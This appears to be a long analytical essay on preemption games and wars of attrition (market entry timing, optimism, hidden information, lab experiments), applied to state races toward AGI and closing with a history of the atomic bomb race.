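Suppose entering first costs 100, entering second costs 40 and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The market's yearly profit has no trend but fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year. A firm without a rival would enter when the profit reached about 9.3 a year. Two competing firms both wait until it reaches 18.6, because a follower would enter immediately and take half the market, so the pioneer has to recover its 100 from half the profits.

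Even at that level, neither firm is sure to enter. A pioneer would earn 9.3 a year and pay 5 in interest on its entry cost, so each year of waiting costs a firm 4.3. A firm saves 60 if its rival enters first. As in the race that neither state wants to quit, each firm's rate of entry is the cost of waiting divided by the gain if its rival moves first, or 4.3/60, about 7.2 per cent a year. If profits stayed at 18.6, the first entry would come after another seven years on average.

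Agreeing in advance who will go first removes only part of this delay. In an ordinary war of attrition, an equilibrium in which one side gives way at once wastes nothing. Here, the firm that has to go first still waits until profits reach 18.6, because it knows it will lose half the market as soon as it enters.

These results depend on the follower getting an equal share while spending much less. When the follower saves less, Dai and colleagues find that moving first or moving second can be better, depending on the size of the market. A state that follows another in developing AGI might well save a lot by copying published methods or hiring people who know what worked, but its copy would be worth little if the first state to succeed keeps most of the benefits.

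### Waiting for a pioneer or outlasting a rival

In a war of attrition, rivals may be waiting for each other to go first or racing until one gives up, and the two look very different from outside. Levin compares the waiting kind to penguins standing at the water's edge until one jumps in and shows the others whether there are sharks. If two states wait in this way, neither launches a crash programme and AGI comes later. Two states trying to outlast each other both run their programmes at full speed for years, because neither government wants to be the one that stops.

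Expecting an early payoff also has opposite effects in the two games. Levin notes that a player's strength depends on the ratio of what it can win to what it loses by waiting. In a contest to outlast a rival, expecting an early payoff raises the value of winning but not the yearly cost of the programme, so the believer is stronger and the sceptic is more likely to quit. When both are waiting for a pioneer, the same expectation mainly raises the loss from waiting, because the believer thinks it is already giving up large benefits. The believer is then weaker and more likely to go first.

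*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) draws a similar contrast. It studies players who each hope that someone else will provide something that benefits them all, and notes that in a contest over a prize, the players who value the prize most hold out longest. A government that is very optimistic about AGI could therefore be the first to start a programme and the last to abandon it.

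### Games with both rushing and waiting

Steg and Thijssen calculate how often the coffee shops in their model go from waiting for each other to racing. They simulate 3,000 possible histories from the same starting point. The shops spend some time in a war of attrition in every history, but in 80 per cent of them, neither shop switches until they are racing to switch first.

The rate at which the shops switch is again the cost of waiting divided by the gain if the rival switches first, F − L. As the new franchise becomes more attractive relative to the old one, F − L shrinks towards zero and the rate rises without limit. If profits changed smoothly and predictably, one of the shops would therefore be certain to switch before a race began. Random changes in profits can bring F − L to zero before either shop switches, so a race can begin. With the same growth rates but no randomness, none of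 the histories ends in a race.

A firm may also wait because its product improves with time. In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), two firms can each bring a new technology to market once, and the longer a firm develops it, the better its product. If the leader's payoff, L, overtakes the follower's payoff, F, while L is still rising, the firms race and rent equalization follows. If L peaks before overtaking F, one firm enters at the peak with a basic product, and the other enters later with a better one and earns more. In this second case, the firms lose no profit by rushing, because neither wants to enter before the other's chosen date.

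This peaceful outcome requires the two products to appeal to different customers. Solving the equations in Dutta and colleagues' example shows that the firms will race unless the most quality-conscious buyer cares about quality about 30 times as much as the least quality-conscious one. They also find that a firm already in the market may have to go first. This firm would enter late even if it went first, because its new product would take sales from its old one. The newcomer can therefore credibly commit to being second by waiting past its own best date for going first.

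In most wars of attrition, waiting costs money. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, consider rivals that earn money while they wait but are penalized for being last. Their main example is two shops that hold old stock when the cost of replacing it rises. Each profits from selling at the old price, and if one raises its price, the other gains its customers. But those extra customers also use up the stock faster, and a shop that advertises a low price with little left to sell may lose business for good. The stock therefore makes waiting profitable but limits how long the shops can wait. Stańczak and Struski suggest that an unused allocation of AI computing could work the same way.

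No pair of fixed dates is stable in this game. If the shops plan to move on different dates, the earlier one would rather wait a little longer, and if they plan the same date, each would rather move just before the other. In equilibrium, they choose their dates at random from a period near the end. If waiting earns 1 a year, being last costs 5 and the stock allows both to wait up to 20 years, each shop picks a date in the last five years. If a shop's income doubles after its rival has moved, both wait longer and pick dates in the last three and a half years.

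The equilibrium depends on both sides committing to their dates in advance. Otherwise, a shop might change its plans after its rival moved, because the penalty is then unavoidable and each day of waiting still brings in money. Stańczak and Struski defend the assumption with cases such as scheduled maintenance, where changing a date is expensive. The assumption is harder to defend for governments that can watch each other and revise their programmes.

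### Wars of attrition in the laboratory

In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) tested how long people hold out against a rival whose costs they do not know. They ran 3,800 contests with nearly 200 students. In each, two students shared a market that earned each 100 points a second. If one left, the other earned 400 a second. The computer gave each student a private cost per second, from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the rest. Every second there was a 1 per cent chance that the round would end. A student with a cost above 100 lost money while both stayed in, but would usually make a profit if the other left.

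In the contests that Oprea and colleagues analysed, the student with the higher cost left first in 76 per cent of cases and the student with the lower cost in 18 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, the round ended before either left. When the difference in costs was large, the higher-cost student almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted leaving times was zero, although no student could have solved the equation behind the prediction during the game.

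The results also support the idea that people give up faster when their rival might never have to leave. A student with a cost below 100 made money even while sharing the market, so never had to leave. The chance of facing such a rival was about 14 per cent with the wide range of costs and under 2 per cent with the narrow one, and contests ended earlier with the wide range.

The experiment gives good support to the symmetric equilibrium, in which the side with more at stake wins. It did not test whether a side that both players know to be weaker leaves at once, because the students started each round with the same information about each other. A 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman is closer to that case. Three players knew one another's payoffs and waited for one of them to volunteer. In theory, one particular player should have done so immediately, but Oprea and colleagues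 report that this player volunteered only 41 per cent of the time. Rivals may therefore face a costly wait even when they know who ought to give way.

The evidence on how long people hold out is also mixed. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) found that subjects gave up earlier than predicted, especially when they could watch their costs rise on a clock. Similar subjects spent more than predicted when both sides paid their full bid whether they won or lost.

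Unlike these experiments, the one in *Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, lets players attack each other. A player can fight, flee or keep waiting, and earns a bonus on top of the prize if the other flees without a battle. For medium-sized bonuses, the theory predicts that weaker players will flee before stronger ones start to fight, so allowing time to pass should reduce the number of battles. The experiment broadly supported the predictions, but some players attacked when they would have done better to let their opponent flee.

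## What changes when one rival expects the payoff sooner

In the preemption games described so far, both rivals put the same value on the prize. Suppose instead that they openly disagree about when it will pay off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence, but it treats the cost of an uncontrolled system as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs about that cost to future work. The closest formal work to the case of open disagreement about timing is about firms entering markets.

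### Disagreement about the start date

In the adoption example, the technology's price starts at 40 and falls by 5 per cent a year. A firm earns 2 a year while it alone has the technology and 1 a year once both have it. Suppose firm A, the believer, thinks the technology will earn money from the day a firm buys it. Firm B, the sceptic, thinks it will earn nothing before year 20, whoever owns it. They agree about everything else.

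The value of following is still 2.5 for both, because a follower buys in year 27.7, when both firms expect the technology to pay. The value of leading differs. If B bought before year 20, it would pay the price at once and then, as it sees things, wait for the income to start. With x again standing for e^(−0.05t), B's payoff from leading before year 20 is

L = 9.7 − 40x².

The 9.7 is what B would pay today for an income of 2 a year from year 20 to year 27.7 and 1 a year after that. L reaches 2.5 in year 17.1, so that is B's preemption date, while A's is still year 5.8.

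| Year of first move | L for A, the believer | L for B, the sceptic | F for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 2.5 | −12.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | −5.0 | 2.5 |
| 13.9 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
| 17.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

A knows that B will not buy before year 17.1, so it can wait until its own best date, year 13.9, as if nobody could beat it to the technology. It expects to gain 5. Rent equalization fails because it requires a rival who is willing to move a little earlier each time, and B is not. If both firms were believers, the first purchase would come in year 5.8, and if both were sceptics, in year 17.1. In either case the firms would be identical again, and each would expect to gain only 2.5.

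A smaller disagreement has a smaller effect. If B thinks that earnings will start in year 5, nothing changes, because neither firm would have bought before year 5.8 anyway. If B thinks they will start in year 10, its preemption date is year 8.7, so A buys just before then and expects 4.1. Once B's expected start date is later than about year 16.5, A can wait for its own best date, and an even later expected date doesn't change when A buys.

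The 5 is only what A expects. If B turns out to be right, A will have paid 10 in today's money for an income worth 9.7, a loss of 0.3. If two believers compete and both are wrong, the one that buys in year 5.8 pays 22.5 for the same income and loses 12.8. Most of that loss comes from the race to buy first. A believer whose rival is a sceptic can wait for a lower price, which also reduces its loss if it is wrong.

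### Disagreement about growth

Rivals can also agree that the payoff has started and disagree about how fast it will grow. Whalley and Zhang (2019), in *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry*, study two entrepreneurs who can each pay a fixed cost, I, to enter a market. An entrepreneur alone in the market earns yearly revenue of x·D_m, and once both have entered, each earns x·D_d, where x is the level of demand and D_m and D_d are constants. Demand fluctuates randomly around a growth trend. A realist knows the true trend, ν, and an optimist overestimates it by a fixed amount.

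Each entrepreneur decides by watching demand, so the answer is a level of demand at which to enter and not a date. With a discount rate r and volatility η, a follower enters when demand reaches

y = [β / (β − 1)] · (r − ν) · I / D_d,

where

β = 1/2 − ν/η² + √[(ν/η² − 1/2)² + 2r/η²]

and ν is the growth rate that this particular entrepreneur expects. The first proposition of Whalley and Zhang is that an optimist's y is lower than a realist's. A follower has nobody left to fear, so it behaves like a firm without rivals, and a firm that expects faster growth has more reason to get in.

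The leader's payoff depends on when the other entrepreneur will follow:

L(x) = D_m·x/(r − ν) − I − [(D_m − D_d)·y/(r − ν)] · (x/y)^β.

The first two terms are the value of having the market to oneself forever, less the cost of entry. The last term is the income the leader loses once demand reaches the rival's y. A lower y makes this loss larger because the rival enters sooner. The second proposition follows from this. If A becomes more optimistic, its y falls, so leading is worth less to B. B's value of following is unchanged because A is already in the market when B follows. B therefore needs higher demand before it would rather lead than follow.

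In one of their numerical examples, the discount rate is 5 per cent, true growth is 2 per cent a year, volatility is 30 per cent, and revenue is 2 per unit of demand alone and 1 each together. Let entry cost 100 and let an optimist expect growth of 3 per cent. A realist follows when demand reaches 11.16 and an optimist when it reaches 10.55. Solving for the levels at which leading and following are worth the same gives the first entry:

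- at a demand of 3.15 if both are optimists;
- at 3.40 if both are realists;
- at 3.51 if one is an optimist and the other a realist.

The lone optimist would be willing to lead once demand reaches 3.05, but its realistic rival will stay out until 3.51 and waiting is valuable, so the optimist enters just before 3.51. This is a little later than a realist in its place would have entered. Without a rival, the optimist would wait until 5.28. Greater optimism delays entry further. If the optimist expects growth of 4 per cent, for example, the first entry comes at 3.62. Once the rival's threat is so weak that the optimist can enter at its own preferred level, more optimism brings entry forward, as it does for a firm with no competition.

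Two optimists also expect each other to follow quickly, which by itself would make them slower to lead. But each puts a much higher value on the years it would spend alone in the market, and that outweighs the shorter lead. Whalley and Zhang prove that optimism raises the rival's threshold. Optimism also lowered the optimist's own threshold in every simulation they ran, but they don't prove this in general.

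By its own estimate, the lone optimist gets 116.9 from leading and would get 109.8 from following, so rent equalization fails here too. Some of the optimist's advantage over a realist remains when payoffs are valued at the true growth rate. When demand is at 3.40, the optimist's position is worth 55.1, while either of two realists would have 53.6. The optimist gains because its rival expects it to follow quickly and so leaves it more time. This advantage disappears when both rivals are optimists and are wrong about growth. The one that leads at 3.15 then gets a payoff truly worth 42.5, less than the 48.1 that a realist facing another realist would have had at the same level of demand.

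### Is one believer faster or slower than none?

In both examples, the earliest move comes when both rivals are believers. When a believer faces a sceptic, the believer moves first and keeps what it believes is a gain. The examples differ in how having one believer compares with having none.

| Who is playing | Start date: year of first move | Growth: demand at first move |
|---|---|---|
| Two believers | 5.8 | 3.15 |
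| One believer, one sceptic | 13.9 | 3.51 |
| Two sceptics | 17.1 | 3.40 |

A lone believer moves at its own best time or just before its rival would, whichever is earlier. In the start-date example, the believer's own best time comes first, so it doesn't wait until year 17.1 and moves about three years before either of two sceptics would. In the growth example, the believer would like to wait much longer, but its rival would then move first, so the rival's threshold determines when the believer moves. That threshold is slightly higher when the believer is known to be a quick follower.

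The effects also differ greatly in size. The gap between 3.40 and 3.51 is 3 per cent, and demand that fluctuates by 30 per cent a year can cross it within weeks. In the start-date example, the gap between a contest with two believers and a contest with one is eight years. The growth example therefore doesn't show that a single believer makes a contest noticeably slower than two sceptics would. The larger and more dependable effect is that a contest between two believers starts earlier than any other.

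The small delay also depends on the follower being able to enter. If the first to move takes everything, as Tan assumes for AGI, it no longer matters how quickly the loser would have followed. With the growth numbers, an optimist breaks even at a demand of 1.0 and a realist at 1.5. Two optimists therefore move at 1.0, two realists move at 1.5, and an optimist facing a realist moves just before demand reaches 1.5. In the start-date example, two believers buy immediately. B, the sceptic, breaks even by buying in year 10, so A has to move just before then. Two sceptics would move in year 10.

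Winner-take-all contests therefore make every first move earlier, but the believer keeps its advantage. A expects to gain 9.5 by buying in year 10, almost as much as the 10 it would get with no rival. If both rivals were believers, racing would have destroyed the whole gain. So if the prize is indivisible, the share lost to racing depends even more on whether both sides believe in it.

Vilanova (2024), in *Optimism, market entry and competitive deterrence*, reaches a related result for winner-take-all markets in which entrepreneurs enter in sequence and some overestimate their own projects. When the market is too small to reward two firms, optimism usually benefits entrepreneurs with poor projects because it helps them scare off rivals with better ones. This benefit is greatest when a moderate share of entrepreneurs are optimists.

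### Rivals of unequal strength

So far, the believer and the sceptic have had the same costs and revenues. Economists have more thoroughly studied the opposite case, in which the rivals share beliefs but one has lower costs or higher revenues. Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, show that rent equalization fails here for the same reason as between a believer and a sceptic. The firm with lower costs enters at its own best level of demand or at the level where its rival would start to preempt, whichever is lower. In either case, it strictly prefers leading to following.

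Small differences between rivals can affect both timing and payoffs. Suppose that both firms in the adoption example are believers, but B has to pay 10 per cent more than A to adopt at any date. B's preemption date moves from 5.8 to 8.4 years, and A's payoff rises from 2.5 to 4.5. The effect would be roughly the same if B instead thought that earnings would start in year 10. If B has to pay 50 per cent more, there is no date at which it would rather lead than follow.

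Kong and Kwok (2006), in *Real options in strategic investment games between two asymmetric firms*, call a leader in this position dominant because it can choose its date as if it had no rival. They call a leader that has to hurry preemptive. They let both revenues and costs differ, and find that each firm's strength depends on two ratios: its cost relative to its revenue when alone in the market, and its cost relative to its revenue when sharing it. The second ratio matters because a firm that does well in a shared market will follow quickly, which discourages the other from leading. An optimist also follows quickly, so it discourages a realist in the same way.

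A cost advantage doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so a firm with lower costs that leads will keep the extra profit. But a firm that leads because it expects the payoff sooner may find that its apparent advantage was a forecasting error.

An unequal contest can also help the weaker side. Pawlina and Kort find that a high-cost firm can gain when its costs rise further, because its stronger rival then feels safe enough to delay, and the weaker firm keeps its existing profits for longer. Doubt about the payoff can have the same effect. In the version of the adoption example where each firm already earns 0.8 a year, two believers who race get 6.5 each. If B is a sceptic and the firms still race, A waits until year 17.1 and expects 14.0, while B expects 11.7, so each is better off according to its own beliefs.

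But inequality can also leave both firms worse off. Pawlina and Kort show that two firms with similar costs may wait and invest together, and that a rise in one firm's cost can lead them to preempt each other instead, which leaves both with less. Doubt about the start date does not have this effect in the adoption example. The best time to break an agreement to wait is year 24.1, when both firms think the technology pays, so their earlier disagreement no longer matters.

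In the original start-date example, suppose that A, the believer, has higher costs than B, who still expects no earnings before year 20. A still buys first as long as its costs are less than about 36 per cent above B's. If they are 40 per cent higher, B buys first, but the threat of A buying forces it to do so in year 16.6, although it would have preferred to wait until year 20. A sceptic with lower costs can therefore end up buying years before it expects any earnings, because a higher-cost rival is about to buy.

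Whalley and Zhang find the same trade-off for growth. An optimist can enter before a realist who has lower costs and higher revenues, provided the realist's advantage is not too great. Optimism outweighs a larger disadvantage when demand is less volatile. If two firms in the market would compete fiercely, optimism can also let a firm that is strong in a shared market enter before one that is stronger alone.

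These results are for two players, and adding a third can change who moves first. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) models a new market that one strong firm and two weak ones can enter. If the strong firm enters first, the weak firms race each other to be second, which shortens its time alone in the market. If a weak firm enters first, the strong firm can wait longer to follow because the other weak firm is little threat, so the leader has the market to itself for longer. For some profit levels, a weak firm therefore enters first. A believer facing two sceptics might have the same problem if its move set them racing each other to follow, but nobody appears to have worked out that case.

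### Confidence in the technology and confidence in oneself

A player may expect an early payoff because it thinks the technology is nearly ready or because it thinks highly of its own abilities. The start-date and growth examples are about the technology, so the optimistic player thinks its rival could profit just as much but doesn't realize it. *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry* (Pires and Santos-Pinto, 2020) studies players' confidence in their own abilities.

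In Pires and Santos-Pinto's model, two firms choose how much to produce and whether to commit to that amount in the first period or the second. Committing first can push the rival into producing less, but the rival may commit at the same time. Each firm's costs are high or low with equal probability, and only that firm receives information about them. One firm always reads its information correctly. The other mistakes high costs for low ones with probability s. In the equilibrium they examine, a firm commits in the first period if it thinks its costs are low and waits if it thinks they are high.

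The rational firm therefore commits early half the time, and the overconfident one does so with probability (1 + s)/2. If s is 0.5, the overconfident firm commits early 75 per cent of the time and has a 37.5 per cent chance of being the only early mover, three times the rational firm's chance. The chance that both commit early is also 37.5 per cent, up from 25 per cent when both firms are rational. The rational firm always earns less than it would against another rational firm. The overconfident one earns more if the gap between high and low costs is small, but if the gap is large, its losses from producing too much outweigh its gains from leading.

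This equilibrium no longer exists once s exceeds roughly two thirds. The rational firm then expects its rival to commit early almost regardless of the rival's costs, and would rather wait and respond even when its own costs are low. Other equilibria exist at every level of overconfidence, including one in which the rational firm always goes first. Overconfidence is therefore less closely tied to leading than optimism about growth is in Whalley and Zhang's model, where the more optimistic of two otherwise identical firms leads for certain.

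A government's reason for expecting AGI soon affects what it should expect from its rival. A government that expects AGI soon because it thinks the problem is easy should expect its rival to catch up quickly once the rival tries. One that expects it soon because it trusts its own researchers may expect a long lead. The second government has more to gain from going first and less reason to hurry, even though both expect AGI soon.

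### Whether beliefs stay fixed

All these results assume that players keep their beliefs despite what they observe. Whalley and Zhang defend this assumption by treating optimism as a personal trait. They cite evidence that people are slow to take in bad news, and a 2012 study by Dawson and Henley which found that people who became self-employed were more optimistic beforehand. This evidence about individuals is a poor basis for a theory of governments, which change their leaders and employ people to challenge their views.

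Disagreement about growth is easier to defend because the evidence accumulates very slowly. When demand fluctuates by 30 per cent a year, 25 years of data still leave a standard error of 6 percentage points on the growth trend. An optimist who expects 3 per cent and a realist who expects 2 per cent could watch the same market for their whole careers without either having to revise their forecast.

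When A buys in year 13.9 and begins to earn money, B learns at once that it was wrong about the start date. In the example this changes nothing, because a follower waits until year 27.7 on either view. But if B expected no earnings before year 40, it would plan to follow only then, and A would expect a payoff of 7.3 if it took that plan at face value. However, B would surely revise its plan after watching A earn 2 a year, so A should count on only 5. In general, a firm that hopes for a longer lead from its rival's doubts can rely on them less once it starts to earn.

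Rivals may also learn from each other's decisions before the outcome is known. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, analyse entry when firms both compete and learn from one another. Their game has a first-mover advantage early on and a second-mover advantage later. A sceptic that learns from a believer's crash programme without running its own would be in the second mover's position. It would then be waiting partly for the information, and not only because of its doubts.

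### Whether beliefs are known

A's patience in the start-date example depends on knowing that B is a sceptic. If A mistakenly thought B was a believer, it would expect a race from year 5.8 and might buy eight years earlier than it needed to. Models of open disagreement avoid this problem by assumption. Pires and Santos-Pinto, for example, assume that the overconfident firm knows its rival thinks it may be mistaken, but believes the rival is wrong.

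*Belief Dispersion and Entrepreneurial Entry* (Gans, 2026) drops the assumption and lets founders know only the range of views their rivals might hold. A founder enters only if its own conviction is strong enough given how optimistic it expects its rivals to be. Optimism is valuable to a founder when it expects rivals not to share it, which fits both worked examples. Favorable evidence that only the founder sees makes it more willing to enter, but the effect is weaker if the whole market sees the evidence, because rivals are encouraged too. In the start-date example, if A convinced B from the outset that earnings could start at once, A's expected payoff would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the first purchase would move from year 13.9 to year 5.8.

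## When neither side can see what the other expects

A believer that mistakes a sceptic for another believer moves early to preempt a rival that isn't racing to move first. In the adoption example, it buys in year 5.8 instead of year 13.9, which by its own estimate halves its gain from 5 to 2.5.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. Suppose a believer mistakes another believer for a sceptic and plans to wait until year 13.9, but the rival buys first. The firm that waited then follows in year 27.7 and gets 2.5, which is all it could have expected from a race. A believer with any doubt about its rival therefore has a reason to wait past year 5.8. A government might still see this mistake as serious, because the rival that moves first could gain as much as 5, and governments often care about a rival's gains as well as their own.

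### Doubt about whether the rival will go first

Hendricks models this kind of doubt. Each of two firms is either an innovator, which can adopt a new technology first, or an imitator, which can only copy a rival that has already adopted it. Each firm knows only its own type. A believer who would like to buy in year 13.9 can treat a sceptic who won't buy before year 17.1 as an imitator, so the model also applies when neither firm knows what the other expects.

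Two believers can't both be certain to buy at the preemption date. If they were, a believer who let the date pass would convince its rival that it was a sceptic. The rival would then wait until year 13.9, so the believer would do better by letting the date pass. Hendricks shows that there is only one equilibrium when the gain from preemption is large. In it, believers wait for a while after the preemption date, then may buy at any moment, and are certain to have bought by their own best date. Once the waiting period ends, the chance per year that the rival buys is L′/(L − F), where L′ is the rate at which the value of leading is rising. At that rate, the gain from waiting a little longer offsets the risk of being beaten.

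In the adoption example, suppose each believer thinks its rival is a sceptic with probability q. Solving Hendricks's equations shows that nobody buys until L reaches 2.5 × (1 + q), which is also each believer's expected gain.

| Probability that the rival is a sceptic | Earliest purchase (year) | Typical first purchase, two believers | Typical purchase, believer facing a sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
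| 10% | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Each knows what the other expects | – | 5.8 | 13.9 |

Hidden expectations delay the first move when both rivals are believers and bring it forward when only one is. If a rival is equally likely to be a believer or a sceptic, two believers typically wait until year 8.3 when expectations are hidden, instead of racing in year 5.8 when they are open. A believer facing a sceptic buys in about year 8.8 instead of year 13.9. A believer's average gain is 3.75 in either case, because its extra gains against other believers are offset by its losses against sceptics.

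Small doubts have little effect in this example, but Hendricks shows that they can matter more when the follower's payoff also rises over time. If L and F both rise linearly and F rises 80 per cent as fast as L, a 1 per cent doubt is enough to make both firms wait for 40 per cent of the time between the preemption date and the best date.

Hendricks supports this with experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey on the centipede game, a version of grab-the-dollar in which the players take turns. In theory the first player should take the pot at once, but the first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results well by assuming that players saw a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never take the pot first.

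### Hidden costs

In practice, a government may think its rival could be any of many types, not just one of two. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) models two firms that can each pay to take over the same fluctuating stream of income. The first to invest gets all of it. Each firm knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of its rival's. It learns more only when income reaches a new high and the rival still doesn't invest, which rules out the lowest of the rival's possible costs.

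A firm invests when income reaches a certain multiple of the level at which it would break even. That multiple is

(β + h) / (β + h − 1),

where β depends on the interest rate and on how income grows and fluctuates, as in Whalley and Zhang's model. The threat from the rival is h, the percentage chance that it invests when income rises by 1 per cent. With no threat, the formula gives the multiple for a firm without rivals. As h grows, the multiple falls towards 1 and the option value disappears.

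With an interest rate of 2.5 per cent, no growth and volatility of 10 per cent, a firm without rivals waits for 1.56 times its break-even level. With a rival, that multiple falls to 1.30 if the rival's possible costs are widely spread (h = 1.5) and to 1.04 if they are tightly bunched (h = 24). A firm that expects its rival to be much like itself therefore behaves almost as if it were in an open race.

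The effect of secrecy depends on how much the two firms' costs actually differ. If they knew each other's costs, the lower-cost firm could safely wait until its rival was about to break even. With h at 1.5, secrecy therefore delays the first investment if the rival's cost is less than 30 per cent higher, and brings it forward if the difference is greater. The same pattern appears with two believers and with a believer and a sceptic.

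Lambrecht and Perraudin note that the hidden factor can be anything that consistently raises or lowers the income level at which a firm invests, not just cost. A private forecast of growth could be one such factor. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the hidden factor was each student's cost.

### Hidden progress and hidden rivals

A state may know that its rival has a programme but not how far it has got. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that each improve an invention at random times and keep the improvements secret. Either can end the race by patenting what it has. In the equilibria the paper studies, a firm patents once its invention reaches a certain standard. That standard falls over time because each firm grows more worried that its rival is about to finish, even though it has heard nothing new.

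Suppose improvements come once a year on average and add an average of 1 to the invention's value. The loser gets nothing, research has no running cost and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A firm without rivals would patent when its invention was worth 10. With a hidden rival, the standard for patenting also starts at about 10 but eventually falls towards 0.9.

If the firms could see each other's progress, they would patent by the time their two inventions were worth about 1.8 in total. Each firm's fear of being beaten at a low value would make the other willing to patent at an even lower one, so the value they waited for would collapse at once. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy makes such races last longer. But a rival would grow more afraid of a secret AGI programme each year, even if the programme was making no progress.

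A player may not even know whether they have a rival. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2013), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, give the example of Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a full account of natural selection but published a short one in 1858 after learning that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea. In their model, two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time, and the first to publish gets all the credit. Each keeps the breakthrough secret while developing it, so neither knows whether the other has had one.

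When breakthroughs come at a constant rate, a researcher publishes once the growth rate of the idea's value falls to the rival's breakthrough rate. In one example, a researcher would develop an idea for 13.86 years with no rival, but only 0.93 years if the rival needs a year on average to have a breakthrough. By the same formula, it is about eight years if the rival needs 20 years on average. A state that thinks a rival breakthrough is decades away can therefore still be patient, even if it can't rule out that one has already happened.

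Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider researchers of unequal ability. The researcher who has breakthroughs less often publishes less developed work because he or she faces a stronger rival. If the same holds for states, the state that thinks it is behind has more reason to cut corners.

In Hendricks's model, the longer a firm waits, the more likely it seems to be an imitator. In the adoption example, a believer that starts with even odds that its rival is a sceptic should raise that probability to 82 per cent if it has seen no purchase by year 10. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, find that a rival's inaction is less reassuring when new rivals can appear at any time. A player still gains by seeming absent, but eventually the risk that a rival has just arrived is so high that any player who enters moves immediately. Governments are probably closer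 to this case, because a sceptical government can become a believer after an election or an impressive test result.

### When secrecy makes rivals hurry

Secrecy has a different effect when it hides whether a rival has moved. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) studies two players who can pay to learn whether a risky project is worth starting. Neither can see what the other learns or whether it has already started. Bai finds that this strengthens the motive to preempt, so the players tend to investigate less before acting. In one equilibrium, they decide immediately without investigating. This can happen even when information is free, because investigating gives the rival time to move first.

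Hidden failures can instead delay investment. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti point out in *Negative Results in Science* that a player that finds itself first may have been left alone because its rival privately discovered a problem with the project. Players therefore gather more evidence before investing, and they wait longer when results are more likely to be private.

*The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) models two researchers who run experiments without knowing whether a major discovery is possible. Either can stop at any time and publish a minor result. Sharing results makes them search for longer when they strongly doubt that the discovery is possible, when discoveries are rare even if it is, and when many experiments produce nothing. Early AGI research might have met these conditions, but they fit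 less well once two states are both making steady progress.

### Whether to reveal or hide expectations

A sceptic can gain by revealing its scepticism if it has something to lose when its rival moves. In the version of the adoption example where the firms already have an income, a sceptic whose rival mistakes it for a believer may lose that income in year 5.8. If it could prove its scepticism, it could keep the income until year 17.1. In the original version, the sceptic has no income to protect, so it gains nothing from the proof.

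A sceptic will find it hard to prove that it is one, because a believer has the same reason to claim to be a sceptic. A believer facing another believer could gain almost 5 instead of 2.5 by making its rival relax. A government's statement that AGI is decades away is therefore weak evidence by itself. Actions that would set a believer back, such as selling scarce AI chips to the rival or postponing new data centres, are more convincing.

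A believer gains less from hiding its belief when its rival is a sceptic, because the sceptic isn't about to move anyway. Hiding it still avoids giving the sceptic a reason to change its mind. In a war of attrition, however, the believer would want its rival to know how determined it is.

### The atomic bomb

The race for the atomic bomb began with guesses about what Germany believed. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant for research was only $6,000.

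In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a memorandum explaining how a bomb could work with a small amount of uranium-235. They had no information that Germany was building one, but they reasoned that German scientists could have reached the same conclusion because the relevant physics had been published. They thought the best defence was to have the same weapon. They believed a bomb was possible and assumed that a competent rival with the same evidence would believe it too.

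The two sides made opposite decisions in 1942. German army officials concluded early that year that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The historian Mark Walker argues that their judgement was reasonable because they expected the war to end within a few years at most. On 4 June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer later wrote that he dropped the bomb project that autumn because the physicists said it would take at least three or four years. Work continued on a small reactor. The whole German programme cost about 8 million Reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million.

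On 17 June 1942, less than two weeks after Speer's briefing, Roosevelt approved a $90 million plan to build production plants. A month earlier, James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, had argued against choosing a single production method because a three-month delay could be fatal if Germany was close to a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from that summer, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945. About half of that went on two plants that separated uranium by different methods. Haste was part of the reason for building both, although engineers eventually used them in sequence.

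The Allies took a long time to find conclusive evidence about the German programme. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to investigate German science, found it in November 1944. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from captured papers in Strasbourg that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

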